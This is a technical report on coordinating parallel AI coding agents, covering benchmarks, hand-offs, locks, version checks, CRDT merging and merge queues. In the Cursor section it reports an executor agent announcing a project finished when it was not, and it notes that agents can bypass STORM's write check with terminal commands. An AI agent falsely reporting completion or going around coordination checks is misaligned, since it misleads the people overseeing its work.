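Most of the Claude agents in ParallACT sent a message before editing anything, but they looked for replies mainly at the start and end of their work. They left about a third of the messages unread, and read fewer than a quarter before their own first edit. Late reading can't fully explain the poor results, however, because CooperBench delivered messages automatically and they still didn't raise success.

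The agents' messages were mostly relevant. On contradictory tasks, the agents discussed the code they shared in 88% of conversations, and in 59% they agreed on something concrete, such as a function's arguments or who would edit what. Yet 61% of the runs with an agreement ended in a merge conflict, and only 19% of those succeeded. Often both agents wrote the agreed design into the same function, and differences in variable names, quotation marks or import order caused a conflict. In other runs, each agent left the merging to its partner, or both avoided the disputed code.

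These agents lacked an agreement that only one of them would write the shared part. When the researchers showed each agent its partner's request, the agents assigned the disputed code to one of them in 85% of conversations on contradictory tasks, and merge conflicts fell from about two thirds of runs to less than a fifth. Runs with an agreed owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the rest, although only about seven runs had no owner. In 15% of conversations, one agent did both tasks while the other withdrew.

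Success rose from 32% to 56% when the prompt included the other agent's request, but the prompt changed in other ways too. It told the agents that their changes would be merged and that both requests had to work afterwards, and it gave them a command that waits up to 90 seconds for a message. The ordinary messaging prompts had neither the merge information nor the command. They described the other agent as working "in this same repository at the same time", so an agent could reasonably have assumed that both were editing the same files. Some of the improvement may have come from learning about the merge, which any developer could mention in a prompt.

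### How edit history increased overwriting

Mediratta and colleagues varied how much an agent could see when it took over another agent's work. It always had the current files, and in half the conditions it could also look through Git's record of the previous agent's edits. Overwriting doubled when agents had access to this record, from 15% to 30% of hand-offs (*p* < 0.001), although the researchers had expected the history to help agents preserve each other's work. They counted an overwrite whenever an agent removed at least half of the lines its predecessor had just added.

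The transcripts suggest a reason. An agent that can't see the history tends to build on a function's existing behavior. When the history shows that another agent recently changed the function, and the change doesn't match the agent's own request, it often concludes that the other agent attempted the same task and got it wrong. The history doesn't make clear that the change was for a different developer's request.

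In the runs with four turns, an agent could also reinstate work the other had removed. This happened in 15% of runs without the Git history and 39% with it. The history made this easier because Git can restore an old version with a single command.

The first agent's feature worked in 37% of runs with an overwrite and 73% of runs without one. Access to the history had a smaller effect on joint success. With one hand-off, Claude Opus 4.8 went from 54% to 50% on contradictory tasks and stayed at 77% on complementary ones. Models with downloadable weights fell from 60% to 53% on contradictory tasks, a significant drop when all six combinations of model and agent program are pooled. The overwriting measure compares exact lines, so it also counts rewrites that preserve a function's behavior.

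An obvious remedy, which none of ParallACT's hand-offs used, would be to pass on the first agent's request along with its code, so that the second agent knows what the changes are for.

### Awareness, messages and finished code

People may call agents "visible" to one another when each agent merely knows that others exist, when it can receive their messages, or when it can read their code. ParallACT makes it possible to compare the value of each kind of visibility. The last two columns of the table below show averages over the six combinations that used models with downloadable weights, on all 155 tasks. The messages row uses the best of the four channels, so it slightly overstates the value of messaging.

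| What the agents had | Claude, contradictory | Claude, complementary | Other models, contradictory | Other models, complementary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about each other | 16% | 57% | 19% | 53% |
| Knowledge that a peer exists | 26% | 60% | 19% | 58% |
| Messages as well | 32% | 77% | 28% | 66% |
| A peer's finished code, through a hand-off | 54% | 77% | 60% | 71% |

Knowing only that a peer was present made little difference, probably because an agent that doesn't know what its peer is doing has nothing specific to adapt to. Messages were more useful, though they used more tokens. On complementary tasks, the best channel equalled or came close to a hand-off. Two agents can agree on the form of an identifier in one message, but it is much harder to reconcile two incompatible rewrites of a function by describing them. On contradictory tasks, finished code made by far the biggest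 difference. Accurate messages that a program had written from a finished change also worked well in Xia and colleagues' STALE experiment.

Some of the improvement from a hand-off may come not from seeing another agent's code, but from that code staying unchanged while the second agent works and from having nothing to merge afterwards. The GPT-5.5 runs of CooperBench help separate these effects because the agents in Git pairs worked at the same time. CooperBench reports that adding access to code raised their success from 27% to 56% on the 50-task subset. With a different program running the agents, Git pairs reached only 42%, so access to code doesn't guarantee that agents use it well.

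A capable agent that merges the finished changes might do as well as a hand-off. ParallACT's merging model recovered few failures, but that does not rule this out. The model has only half a billion parameters, and the CooperBench researchers trained it to resolve trivial conflicts using the conflicting lines and a few lines around them. In CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026), a series of small experiments with GPT-5.5, agents wrote two features independently and another agent merged them. This approach passed 5 of 10 tasks, the same as a hand-off, but took almost twice as long.

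### Turn-taking with more than two agents

Both benchmarks mostly use two agents, so a hand-off makes only one of them wait. Hand-offs may look good only because the groups are small.

The number of agents affects the waiting time more directly than it affects the benefit. The second agent does better because it can adapt to existing code, and a tenth agent could do the same. Adding agents is also a problem for parallel work, as CooperBench's results with three and four agents suggest. However, neither benchmark tested a long series of hand-offs, which might fail because agents overwrite each other's work. On contradictory tasks, agents overwrote their predecessor's work in 23% of hand-offs. If that rate held for ten agents changing the same function in turn, the chance of finishing without an overwrite would be about 10%.

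How long agents wait depends on how many of their tasks interact. A hundred agents would form the long queue that Mediratta and colleagues warn about only if they all needed to change the same code. If their tasks interact only in pairs, fifty agents can start immediately, and each of the other fifty waits for one agent to finish. Real projects seem closer to the second case. In Subramanian and colleagues' replay, waiting only for pull requests that actually shared a file added about a fifth as much time as strict turn-taking did.

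*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) proposes a schedule of this kind. Each task covers a part of the code declared in advance. Agents with separate parts work at the same time, and a planner orders the merges so that an interface change enters the main version before any code that relies on it.

It is hard to know what code each task will touch. In *CooperAgents*, a planner divided 14 pairs of closely linked features so that each agent had its own region of code. Twelve of the merges still conflicted, because features often need small changes outside their region, such as an extra import. Two of the 14 pairs passed, compared with 5 for a hand-off and 5 for a single agent. Across 28 pairs, the parallel arrangement broke seven features that a single agent had got right, while the hand-off broke none.

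The experimenters then tried a method that didn't require prediction. Agents worked in parallel, and the system switched to a hand-off only if their changes failed to merge. This halved the time for two short tasks that were separate. But all 30 CooperBench pairs they tried needed the hand-off, including some for which people had written solutions that didn't conflict.

They also tried to protect earlier work in a hand-off by having each agent leave a small test of its own feature, which later agents had to keep passing. On the 14 closely linked pairs, where later agents often seemed to break earlier features, this raised successes from 5 to 8. But it lowered them from 9 to 8 on another 14 pairs and from 5 to 4 on the other 10, where writing the extra tests apparently used up effort for no benefit. Across all 38 pairs, successes rose from 19 to 20.

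Geng and Neubig's CAID already uses hand-offs selectively, because only an engineer whose change conflicts has to rework it on top of the others' finished code. But textual conflicts don't reliably identify some of the tasks that most need a hand-off. In 53% of the failures on ParallACT's complementary tasks, the two halves merged without a conflict but were incompatible in a name, an argument or the shape of the data.

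## Working in one shared workspace

In a shared workspace, agents don't wait for each other to hand off finished code, but they can see and overwrite each other's half-finished changes.

### Sharing without checks

According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), two sessions in one folder can overwrite each other's edits or "validate against a moving target".

As with agents kept apart only by instructions, one agent's half-finished edit can make another's tests fail, and the second agent may then "repair" code that the first is about to change. Tests that wrongly pass are harder to notice. Agent B's tests may pass only because of agent A's temporary workaround, and B will have finished and reported success by the time A removes it.

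Commits can also mix the agents' work, because the folder has a single index, Git's list of changes for the next commit. If B finishes its task and runs `git add -A`, which adds every changed file in the folder to the index, its commit will also include A's unfinished work under B's description. Reverting that commit later will remove part of A's feature as well. Commands that discard changes are worse. For example, `git restore .` discards every agent's unstaged edits to tracked files, including work that Git has no other record of.

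The handbook suggests letting only one session edit while the others review, or giving each session its own files. It calls worktrees the safest default. Developers who want agents to edit the same files at the same time need some other protection, such as locks, a check on each write, or software that merges every edit automatically.

### Locks

Besides making agents wait, locks can block two of them permanently. If A has locked `users.py` and needs `login.py`, while B has locked `login.py` and needs `users.py`, neither can continue until one gives up its lock.

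If an agent crashes or forgets to release a lock, everyone who needs the file is stuck until somebody notices. The usual remedy is to make locks expire. But a slow agent may then lose its lock while still working, and overwrite the next holder's changes when it saves. Locks that expire therefore still need a check at the moment of writing.

Cursor, the code editor company, tried using locks with many agents at once. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) describes a first design in which agents had equal status and coordinated through one shared file. Each agent read the file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. A lock was supposed to stop two agents from claiming the same task.

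Twenty agents working this way did about as much work as two or three would have, and spent most of their time waiting. This is surprising because the lock protected only the coordination file, not the code. Only one agent can hold the lock at a time, so if each agent holds it for a fraction *f* of its working time, any number of them can together do the work of at most 1/*f* agents. A limit of two or three would mean that each agent held the lock for a third to a half of its working time, but adding a line to a file should take only a moment.

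Lin's account fits this, since agents often held the lock too long. They also forgot to release it, failed while holding it, tried to take it when they already had it, and edited the file without it. In a later, longer account, *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin writes that more prompting did not help. Cursor also gave the agents a tool to wait for another agent to finish something, but they rarely used it.

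Ordinary software can avoid most of these mistakes by taking the lock, making the change and releasing the lock in one operation. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature in which agents claim tasks from a shared list. The program locks a file during each claim to prevent two agents from getting the same task, so the agents don't have to remember to do it. Even so, Anthropic recommends a single session, or helpers that report back to one, for work that involves edits to the same file.

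The claims in *AgentRoom* are a looser kind of lock on the code itself, because an agent can still write to a file that another has claimed. The developers chose this because a strict lock would prevent an agent from fixing a bug in a colleague's file, which happened in two of six runs. They also estimated how often agents would collide without claims. If *N* agents each pick one of *K* files at random, the probability that at least two pick the same file is

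*p* = 1 − (1 − 1/*K*)(1 − 2/*K*)…(1 − (*N* − 1)/*K*).

If each agent picks one of five files at random, the chance that at least two pick the same file is 20% for two agents, 52% for three and 81% for four. Agents don't choose at random, though, and two copies of one model given the same goal probably choose the same file more than 20% of the time.

### What Cursor did instead

Cursor next dropped the lock and let agents read the coordination file freely, with a write failing if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was simpler and more reliable, but with nobody in charge, the agents still avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes, and the project went for long periods without progress.

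Giving agents different roles worked better, though it took several tries. In one version, a planner wrote a plan, an executor handed out tasks to workers, and a judge decided whether to run another round. All the agents had to wait for the slowest worker. In the next version, a single executor also did the planning, reviewing and merging. It had too much to do, and sometimes stopped launching new agents, did the work itself, or announced that the project was finished when it wasn't.

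In Cursor's final design, planners divide the project into tasks and can appoint further planners for parts of it. Each worker takes one task, never talks to other workers, and reports to its planner when it finishes on what it did, including any concerns or departures from the plan. Workers edit their own copies of the repository, so they no longer share a workspace for editing. They still receive each other's changes quickly because hundreds of them push to the same branch. The system peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour during a week spent writing a web browser.

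Cursor also removed an agent that checked and merged everyone's work, because hundreds of workers were queueing for it. Requiring every commit to be completely correct also held up work. One small error, such as a typo, could stop the whole system, and many agents would leave their own tasks and get in each other's way trying to fix it. So Cursor decided to tolerate a small, steady number of errors. Lin suggests that an agent could regularly take a snapshot of the code and clean it up before release.

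These are Cursor's accounts of developing its own product, and it changed models along the way, so it is hard to say how much each design change contributed. Lin also says the browser was not meant for outside use and that Cursor expected flaws in its code. The evidence against the first locking scheme is still fairly convincing, because twenty agents doing the work of two or three is too large a loss for a change of model to explain.

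### Checking each write

In place of its lock, Cursor tried optimistic concurrency control, which Kung and Robinson described for databases in 1981. Everyone works without waiting, and the system checks for conflicts only when somebody tries to save. It is called optimistic because it relies on conflicts being rare, so that occasionally redoing some work takes less time than always making everybody wait.

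*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, from May 2026, applies the idea to code in a system called STORM (State-Oriented Management). A manager agent divides the work among engineer agents, which edit one set of files through a special tool. The tool keeps a version number for every file and remembers which version of each file an agent has read. A write is valid only if

*v*<sub>read</sub>(*g*) = *v*<sub>now</sub>(*g*) for every file *g* that the agent has read.

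All the files the agent has read must be unchanged, not just the one it is writing. Suppose `users.py` is at version 3 and contains a function, `find_user`, that looks people up by name. Agent B is writing a login page in `login.py`, which is at version 5.

| Step | What happens | `users.py` | `login.py` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent A reads `users.py`. Agent B reads both files. | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | A changes `find_user` to look people up by email address. STORM accepts the write. | 4 | 5 |
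| 3 | B submits a login page that calls `find_user(name)`. STORM rejects it, because B read version 3 of `users.py`. | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | B reads version 4 and changes its call to `find_user(email)`. | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | B submits the page again. STORM accepts it. | 4 | 6 |

Checking only the target file would have allowed step 3, because nobody else had changed `login.py`. Git would also have merged the two changes without reporting a conflict.

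When STORM rejects a write, it sends the agent the current text of the target file, any changes to that file since the agent read it, and a list of other files that are out of date. It also briefly reserves the target file for that agent, because otherwise two agents could keep invalidating each other's work and never finish.

The rule causes some unnecessary rejections. If A had only added an unrelated function to `users.py`, B would still have had to try again. The more files an agent reads, the more often this happens. If each file has a 5% chance of changing while the agent works, an agent that has read one file can save 95% of the time, but one that has read ten can save only 60% (0.95<sup>10</sup>). A careful agent that reads widely before it edits will therefore have more writes rejected than a careless one.

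*ATM* (Huang, 2026) tries to reduce unnecessary rejections by checking units smaller than a file, such as a function or a single setting. Agents submit the changes they intend to make, and a program decides whether two changes can go ahead together, need combining, must take turns, or should be blocked. A separate component then writes the approved changes, so no agent writes to the governed files directly. The decisions depend on an accurate list of what each proposed change reads and writes, which language-specific software has to work out. Huang's tests cover 20 constructed scenarios and a few recorded cases of agents editing the same file, all under a single controlling program. Huang concludes that the approach is feasible, but not that it is better than the alternatives.

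### What the check misses

STORM protects an agent from changes made before its write, but not from later ones. Suppose agent B had saved its login page, which calls `find_user`, while `users.py` was still at version 3. Agent A, which has read only `users.py`, then changes `find_user`. Everything A has read is up to date, so STORM accepts the change and the login page stops working. Agents taking turns could make the same mistake, but an agent that searched for calls to `find_user` before changing it would find the login page.

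The check also doesn't cover files an agent has never opened. If agent A changes a settings file so that dates start with the day, agent B can still save code that expects the month first. In the earlier example of the price cache and the bulk update, STORM would have stopped agent B only if B had read the file where agent A added the cache.

STORM also doesn't catch duplicated new code. Suppose two agents need to convert text into dates. One writes `parse_date` in `dates.py` and the other writes `to_date` in `timeutils.py`. Neither file existed when the agents read the project, so nothing they read has changed, and STORM accepts both. The project now has two functions for the same job, and they may well treat an ambiguous date differently.

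Agents can also bypass the check by changing files with terminal commands or short scripts instead of STORM's editing tool. STORM can detect these changes afterwards but can't prevent them. It doesn't coordinate commands either, so two agents can run code formatters over the same files at once.

Tests can catch some of what version numbers miss. Zhao's Aegis OS can run a command, such as the project's test suite, before it accepts an agent's changes. If one agent has renamed a function and another still calls it by the old name, the command fails, and the system rejects the changes before they reach any shared file.

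STORM relies partly on comments, which engineers must put above each block they change, giving their identifier and the purpose of the change, for example `# engineer_1: validate numeric inputs before summing`. They must leave each other's comments and code in place unless their own task requires a change. The comments show who changed each block and why. In the ParallACT experiment, agents that could see who had changed what, but not why, overwrote each other's work more often.

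### Automatic convergence

Software can accept all writes and merge them as they arrive, instead of rejecting some. Some collaborative text editors do this with conflict-free replicated data types, or CRDTs. In a text CRDT, every character has a permanent ID, and an insertion refers to the character it follows rather than a position such as "column 14", so it still goes in the right place after other people have typed earlier in the line. If two insertions follow the same character, a fixed rule decides which comes first. Copies that have received the same edits therefore contain the same text, even if the edits arrived in different orders.

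The text can still be wrong. Take a line of a shop's program:

```python
total = price
```

Agent A has to add a tax charged on each item, so it inserts ` + tax` after `price`. Agent B has to allow for several items, so it inserts ` * quantity` in the same place. Depending on the rule for ties, every copy ends up with one of these:

```python
total = price + tax * quantity
total = price * quantity + tax
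```

Three items at 10 each with a tax of 2 per item should total 36, but the first line gives 16 and the second gives 32. Both lines are valid Python, so the program runs, and all the agents have the same wrong code. Git would at least have reported a conflict here.

*CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025) describes a system of this kind for small web applications. One agent writes an outline with a marker for each missing piece, and up to five others fill in the pieces in a shared document. To claim a piece, an agent writes its identifier next to it, waits 50 milliseconds, and starts work if its identifier is still there. If two agents claim the same piece at once, the CRDT keeps the same one of their identifiers in every copy of the document. But Pugachev reports that updates took a median of 50 milliseconds to reach the other agents, and that one in twenty took 200 or more. The wait could therefore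 sometimes be too short, and both agents would start on the same piece.

Pugachev ran six tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 50 times with agents working one after another and 50 times in parallel.

| Task | In sequence | In parallel | Change in time | Change in code length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 45 s | 36 s | −21% | −11% |
| Registration form | 56 s | 52 s | −7% | +10% |
| Markdown editor | 69 s | 64 s | −7% | −12% |
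| Pomodoro timer | 56 s | 76 s | +36% | +82% |
| Dashboard | 64 s | 83 s | +29% | +98% |
| Algorithm visualizer | 66 s | 93 s | +39% | +189% |

Parallel work was faster on three tasks and slower on the other three, for an overall slowdown of 13%. The slower tasks were also the ones where parallel agents wrote far more code. Pugachev concludes that the extra code caused the slowdowns, not poor coordination, because the time per character fell on five of the six tasks. This isn't very persuasive, because a user who asks for a visualizer doesn't benefit from getting 53,000 characters of code instead of 18,000 unless the rest is useful. Poorly coordinated agents might also write the same things twice, and Pugachev's data can't show how much of the extra code was useful. A model grading the results gave the parallel programs higher marks for performance and lower ones for code quality, with almost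 no difference overall.

Every edit merged, and the copies always converged. But when Pugachev inspected 60 of the 600 runs, about 5–10% had semantic conflicts such as duplicate declarations or mismatched types. This is a rough estimate. The paper also gives figures of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones. Both are too high to be conflict rates if the overall rate is 5–10%, so they may be each group's share of the conflicts.

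*AgentRoom* also uses a CRDT, and its tests suggest that merging alone adds little. In the main task, agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 had ten minutes to write a financial ledger, and the same model graded the code from 0 to 1. A single agent averaged 0.544. Two agents with only the merging workspace averaged 0.575, and two that could also claim files and send notes averaged 0.669. Each average comes from 11 to 32 runs, and a further comparison intended to isolate the effect of claims and notes was too small to rule out chance. Averages were lower with more agents, at 0.553 for three and 0.489 for four.

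Two agents in separate folders averaged just 0.456, but this result is weak evidence about worktrees. If both agents had written the same file, the software kept only the later version when it combined the folders and discarded the other agent's update.

The clearest benefit in *AgentRoom* was that the share of runs abandoned after a file or so fell from 31% with one agent to 5% with two. Much of this drop may come simply from having a second agent. If each agent independently gives up 31% of the time, both will give up only about 10% of the time.

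### STORM, worktrees and a single agent

STORM's developers compared it with worktrees and with a single agent on Commit0-Lite, the benchmark of 16 Python libraries that Geng and Neubig used for CAID. The mean score gives every library equal weight, while the share of all tests passed depends mostly on a few libraries with thousands of tests.

| Model | Measure | Single agent | Worktrees | STORM |
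|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mean per library | 66.4 | 63.8 | 82.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | All tests | 20.7 | 24.6 | 46.2 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Mean per library | 75.3 | 57.4 | 70.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | All tests | 34.0 | 16.7 | 61.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Mean per library | 65.2 | 44.0 | 63.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | All tests | 26.8 | 18.5 | 32.3 |

STORM beat worktrees on both measures with every model. With all three models, it also passed more tests in total than a single agent did, but the single agent had a higher mean score with Qwen and DeepSeek. Much of Qwen's gain in total tests came from one very large library, babel, where STORM passed 74.2% of the tests and the single agent passed 3.6%.

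Some of the individual results look doubtful. For Qwen on the library jinja, worktrees and STORM have identical entries, including cost and running time, which may be a copying error. Both score zero, while the single agent scores 98.8. This one library lowers STORM's mean by 6.2 points, more than the 4.8 points by which STORM trails. For DeepSeek, the worktree average includes a zero for a run with no recorded cost or time.

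The paper's highest scores, such as 87.6 with Claude, are "combined" results from STORM and a single agent. The paper describes combining in one place as taking the better run for each task, and in another as counting every test that either run passed. Because the two runs may pass different tests, the second method can give a higher score than either program achieved. A developer with a good test suite could use the first method, but would have to pay for both runs, and the better of two single-agent runs would also beat the average single run.

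### Why STORM and CAID seem to disagree

Geng and Neubig found that worktrees scored 6.0 points higher than a single Claude agent on this benchmark, but in STORM's tests they scored 2.6 points lower. Two libraries account for the reversal. On pyjwt, the single agent passed every test and the worktree team passed 5.8%. On chardet, the single agent passed 99.7% and the worktree team 0.3%. Over the other 14 libraries, worktrees averaged 72.5 and the single agent 61.7, though STORM still led with 85.6. The apparent harm from worktrees therefore depends on two runs, although dropping libraries after seeing the results is not a valid way to compare systems.

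Better models probably explain part of this. Geng and Neubig used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which passed only 6.4% of chardet's tests when working alone, so dividing the work could hardly lower the score. Sonnet 4.6 passed nearly all of them alone, and STORM also did much worse than that, passing 22.1%. Chardet may simply be better suited to a single agent.

The two studies also compared worktrees with different kinds of sharing. Geng and Neubig used a shared folder where only instructions kept the agents apart, whereas STORM adds version checks and comments. Worktrees could easily be better than the first and worse than the second. STORM's developers also tested an instructions-only folder, which scored 65.4, close to the 63.8 for worktrees. The two studies conflict less on PaperBench, where with Claude both found worktrees better than a single agent, and STORM was only 1.4 points ahead of worktrees.

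STORM's advantage may come more from its comments than from its version checks. Removing the comments lowered its mean score with Claude from 82.5 to 70.9, and its share of all tests from 46.2 to 26.6, barely above the 24.6 for worktrees. The version checks and any other differences between STORM and the instructions-only folder added about 5 points to the mean, and the comments added another 12. Nobody has tested the comments in a shared folder without version checks, or in worktrees that merge often.

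STORM kept improving with more engineers, reaching a mean of 87.1 with eight, whereas CAID got worse at eight. One of CAID's failures with eight engineers happened because several of them worked on the same file, a situation STORM's checks are meant to handle.

A fair test would use the same model, the same prompts and the same number of engineers in every arrangement. CAID's two runs on minitorch showed that the manager's plan can matter as much as the arrangement, so the test would also reuse the same division of tasks. Worktree agents should get the same commenting rules as the others and merge as often as CAID's did. STORM describes its worktree engineers as merging after they complete their work, which could leave conflicts undiscovered for longer. Each arrangement would need several runs per library.

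The comparison should also hold cost equal. Running the whole benchmark with Claude cost $292 for STORM, $212 for worktrees and $66 for the single agent, so one STORM run cost more than four single-agent runs.

Finally, the experimenters should decide before the runs which libraries have closely connected parts. STORM's lead over worktrees was 34.6 points on the most connected libraries, where agents should benefit most from seeing each other's work. But the developers' measure of connectedness depended partly on how often work was rejected during the runs, so some libraries may have been rated highly connected because agents struggled there for other reasons.

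## Reviewing and testing the combined changes

A GitHub pull request shows one agent's changes against the version of the code its branch started from. If someone merges another change in the meantime, users may get a combination that nobody has read. In the price-cache example, one person could approve agent A's cache and another agent B's bulk update. Both could be right about the code they reviewed, and the shop would still show customers old prices.

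The person, agent or program that decides which changes enter the main version, called the integrator, is responsible for preventing this. The integrator can test the combined code, have somebody read it, or do both.

### Approvals that go out of date

According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, the site records which lines a pull request adds and removes when somebody approves it. A project can have GitHub cancel the approval if those lines change, for example because the author pushes another commit. This stops an author from getting harmless code approved and then adding something else, but it doesn't help with the cache:

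1. Agents A and B start from the same version of the main branch.
2. A reviewer approves agent B's pull request, which adds `bulk_update`.
3. Somebody merges agent A's cache.
4. Agent B's pull request still adds the same lines, so the approval stands.

The function was correct when the reviewer read it and is now wrong. A project can force a second review by also requiring every branch to include the latest main branch before it merges. Agent B then has to bring the cache into its branch. This changes the common base, so GitHub cancels the approval. But the reviewer will see the same few lines as before, because the cache is now part of the common base. Unless they check what else has changed, they will probably approve it again.

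Keeping branches up to date also takes a lot of testing. If twenty pull requests are open and all the remaining ones update after each merge, the project needs 19 + 18 + … + 1 = 190 extra test runs. Projects can stop requiring branches to be up to date, but GitHub warns that tests may then fail after a merge.

*Keeping Master Green at Scale* (Ananthanarayanan, Saeida Ardekani and colleagues, 2019) reports that at the ride-hailing company Uber, a change's risk of breaking the main branch's build or tests rose with the age of the code it was based on, and was 10–20% when that code was one to ten hours old. Some of these changes may have been both old and risky because they were large. Even so, an agent's branch that waits two days for a reviewer is much older than ten hours, so its risk may be higher.

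### How the risk grows with the number of changes

Twenty open pull requests form 190 pairs. If each pair independently has a probability *p* of failing together, the chance that no pair fails is (1 − *p*)<sup>190</sup>.

| Open pull requests | Pairs | No failing pair if *p* is 1% | No failing pair if *p* is 1 in 834 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 10 | 45 | 64% | 95% |
| 20 | 190 | 15% | 80% |

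These are illustrations, not predictions. The 1% is just a round number, and 1 in 834 is the rate STALE found among Django tasks based on changes people had already reviewed.

The pairs are unlikely to be independent, because one change can be incompatible with many others. Suppose all failures come from a few disruptive changes, such as renaming a function that everyone else calls, and each one fails when combined with any of the other nineteen changes. For 1% of pairs to fail on average, about one change in 200 must be disruptive. The chance that none of the twenty is disruptive is then about 90%, compared with a 15% chance of no failures if the pairs were independent. The average is still 1.9 failing pairs, but a single disruptive change now causes nineteen of them.

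In Uber's data, two concurrent changes to the same parts of the code that worked separately had a 5% chance of failing together. With sixteen such changes, the last had a 40% chance of conflicting with at least one of the other fifteen. If those fifteen risks were independent, the chance would be 1 − 0.95<sup>15</sup>, or about 54%. The observed figure is lower, as one would expect if conflicts cluster to some extent.

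Even testing every pair of changes can miss problems that appear only when three or more are combined. Suppose a page takes 100 milliseconds to load, the limit is 200, and three agents each add a feature that takes 40. Any two features bring the time to 180, but all three bring it to 220. Something similar happened at Uber before it launched a new version of its passenger app. Developers merged hundreds of changes within minutes, and each had passed its tests individually. Together the changes slowed the app so much that its release was considerably delayed, and engineers spent hours searching for the ones responsible.

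Twenty changes can form more than a million combinations, so nobody can test them all, but a project can test each combination before merging it into the main branch.

### How a merge queue works

A merge queue tests each change together with those ahead of it before admitting it to the main version. Suppose three pull requests join in order, and the second is incompatible with the first. With the queue that GitHub's *Managing a merge queue* describes, the following happens:

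1. The queue creates a temporary branch that combines the main branch with pull request 1, and starts the tests.
2. Without waiting for the result, it creates and tests a branch with pull requests 1 and 2, and another with all three. These runs are speculative, because they are useful only if the earlier changes pass.
3. The first branch passes, so pull request 1 can merge.
4. The second branch fails, so the queue removes pull request 2 and gives the reason on its page.
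5. The third branch contains pull request 2, so the queue replaces it with one that contains only 1 and 3, and runs the tests again.
6. The new branch passes, and pull request 3 can merge.

GitHub also has a setting that lets a pull request merge despite failing its tests, as long as the last one in its group passes. This helps when tests fail at random, but it can also allow a broken version to merge if the next change happens to repair it.

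The order of the queue determines which change is rejected. If a test covers the price cache, the queue removes the cache or the bulk update, whichever arrived second. An agent that learns only that its own change failed may write an awkward workaround even when a small edit to the other agent's code would be better.

A merge queue tests the combined changes on temporary branches, but nobody has to review those branches. People approve each pull request before it joins the queue.

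Each failure also delays the changes behind it, because the queue has to retest them all. If each change has a 5% chance of failing, twenty changes in a row will all pass only 36% of the time.

### Uber's SubmitQueue

Uber built its own merge queue, SubmitQueue, to keep its main branches working. During one week before SubmitQueue launched, the main branch for Uber's iPhone apps worked only 52% of the time. Testing changes one after another would have been too slow, because with a thousand changes a day and 30 minutes of tests for each, the last would wait more than 20 days.

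GitHub's queue tests each change on the assumption that all the changes ahead of it will pass. SubmitQueue may also test it without some of those changes, in case they fail. Change 1 needs one test run, change 2 may need a run with or without change 1, and change 3 may need any of four runs, one for each combination of changes 1 and 2. In general, *n* changes have 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 possible runs, but the queue will use the results of only *n* of them.

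SubmitQueue estimates which ones those will be. Let *S*<sub>1</sub> and *S*<sub>2</sub> be the probabilities that changes 1 and 2 pass alone, and *K* the probability that they conflict. The run with all three changes is useful only if change 1 passes and change 2 then passes on top of it, which has probability

*S*<sub>1</sub> × (*S*<sub>2</sub> − *K*).

Suppose three changes are waiting, each passes alone 90% of the time, and changes 1 and 2 have a 5% chance of conflicting. A run that combines all three is useful only if changes 1 and 2 both pass, which has a probability of 0.9 × (0.9 − 0.05), or about 77%. A run with change 3 alone is useful only if both others fail, which has a probability of 1%. SubmitQueue would therefore start the combined run and probably never start the run with change 3 alone.

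The estimates come from a statistical model of past changes. The model was 97% accurate. The number of speculative runs a change had already passed was one of the best predictors of whether it would succeed. The developer's name also helped, though it may be less informative when one agent product writes most of the code.

To avoid testing every change with every other, SubmitQueue works out which parts of the program each change affects, including parts that depend on the edited files. It treats two changes as independent if they affect no part in common, and otherwise as conflicting. Uber's *Bypassing Large Diffs in SubmitQueue* explains that changes that conflict in this way may still merge cleanly in Git. The method can find connections between changes that edit different files, but only if the build system records the dependency. It might treat changes to two programs that exchange data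 over a network as independent, even when one changes the data format.

Ananthanarayanan and colleagues replayed real changes from 2018 at a rate of 500 an hour, with 500 machines to test them. They compared each method with a hypothetical queue that had perfect predictions of which changes would pass.

| Method | Median time to a decision | Time within which 95% had a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect prediction | 1 | 1 |
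| SubmitQueue | 1.26 | 1.22 |
| Assume that every change will pass | 8.8 | 10.1 |
| Treat passing and failing as equally likely | 9.0 | 10.9 |
| Test related changes one at a time | about 80 | about 129 |

SubmitQueue was much faster than the alternatives, but it wasted a lot of computing. *CI at Scale* (Juloori, Lin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that it abandoned 40–65% of its test runs before they finished, because newer ones looked more useful. Small changes also had to wait for large ones ahead of them. Uber now lets a small change go first if it gets the same result with and without the large one. It also skips runs that it is unlikely to need. After these improvements, test runs per change fell from 5.4 to 2.0 for Android, and 95% of changes got through the queue within 17 minutes, down from 25. These figures compare the weeks before and after, so other changes at Uber may have contributed.

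### Testing changes in batches

A project can save computing by testing several changes in a single run and merging them all if it passes. The saving depends on how often changes fail. If each of ten changes has a 5% chance of failing, the batch passes 60% of the time. Suppose that after a failure the project tests the ten individually, each on top of those it has already accepted. The average is then

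1 + 10 × (1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>) ≈ 5 runs,

half as many as without batching. If each change fails 20% of the time, the average is 9.9 runs, so batching saves almost nothing and everyone waits longer.

Splitting a failed batch in half finds a single broken change more quickly, but it can be misleading when two changes are incompatible. If they end up in different halves, both halves pass, and the failure returns when the project combines them.

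Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser, tested changes in large batches at the time of the SubmitQueue paper. Every few hours, it combined the waiting changes and ran about four hours of tests on them. If anything failed, it rejected the whole batch, and engineers looked for the faulty changes by hand. The good changes had to wait for another batch, which could fail because of somebody else's mistake.

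### What a merge queue misses

A merge queue catches only failures that some test covers, so it could easily admit both the price cache and the bulk update.

Changes that each look reasonable can also cause harm in combination. Suppose agent A adds a page where anyone with the role "staff" can download customers' addresses. Agent B gives contractors the same role so that they can book meeting rooms. Contractors can now download every customer's address. Tests that staff can open the page and that contractors can book a room would both pass. Only a test that contractors cannot see the addresses would fail, and neither agent had a reason to write one.

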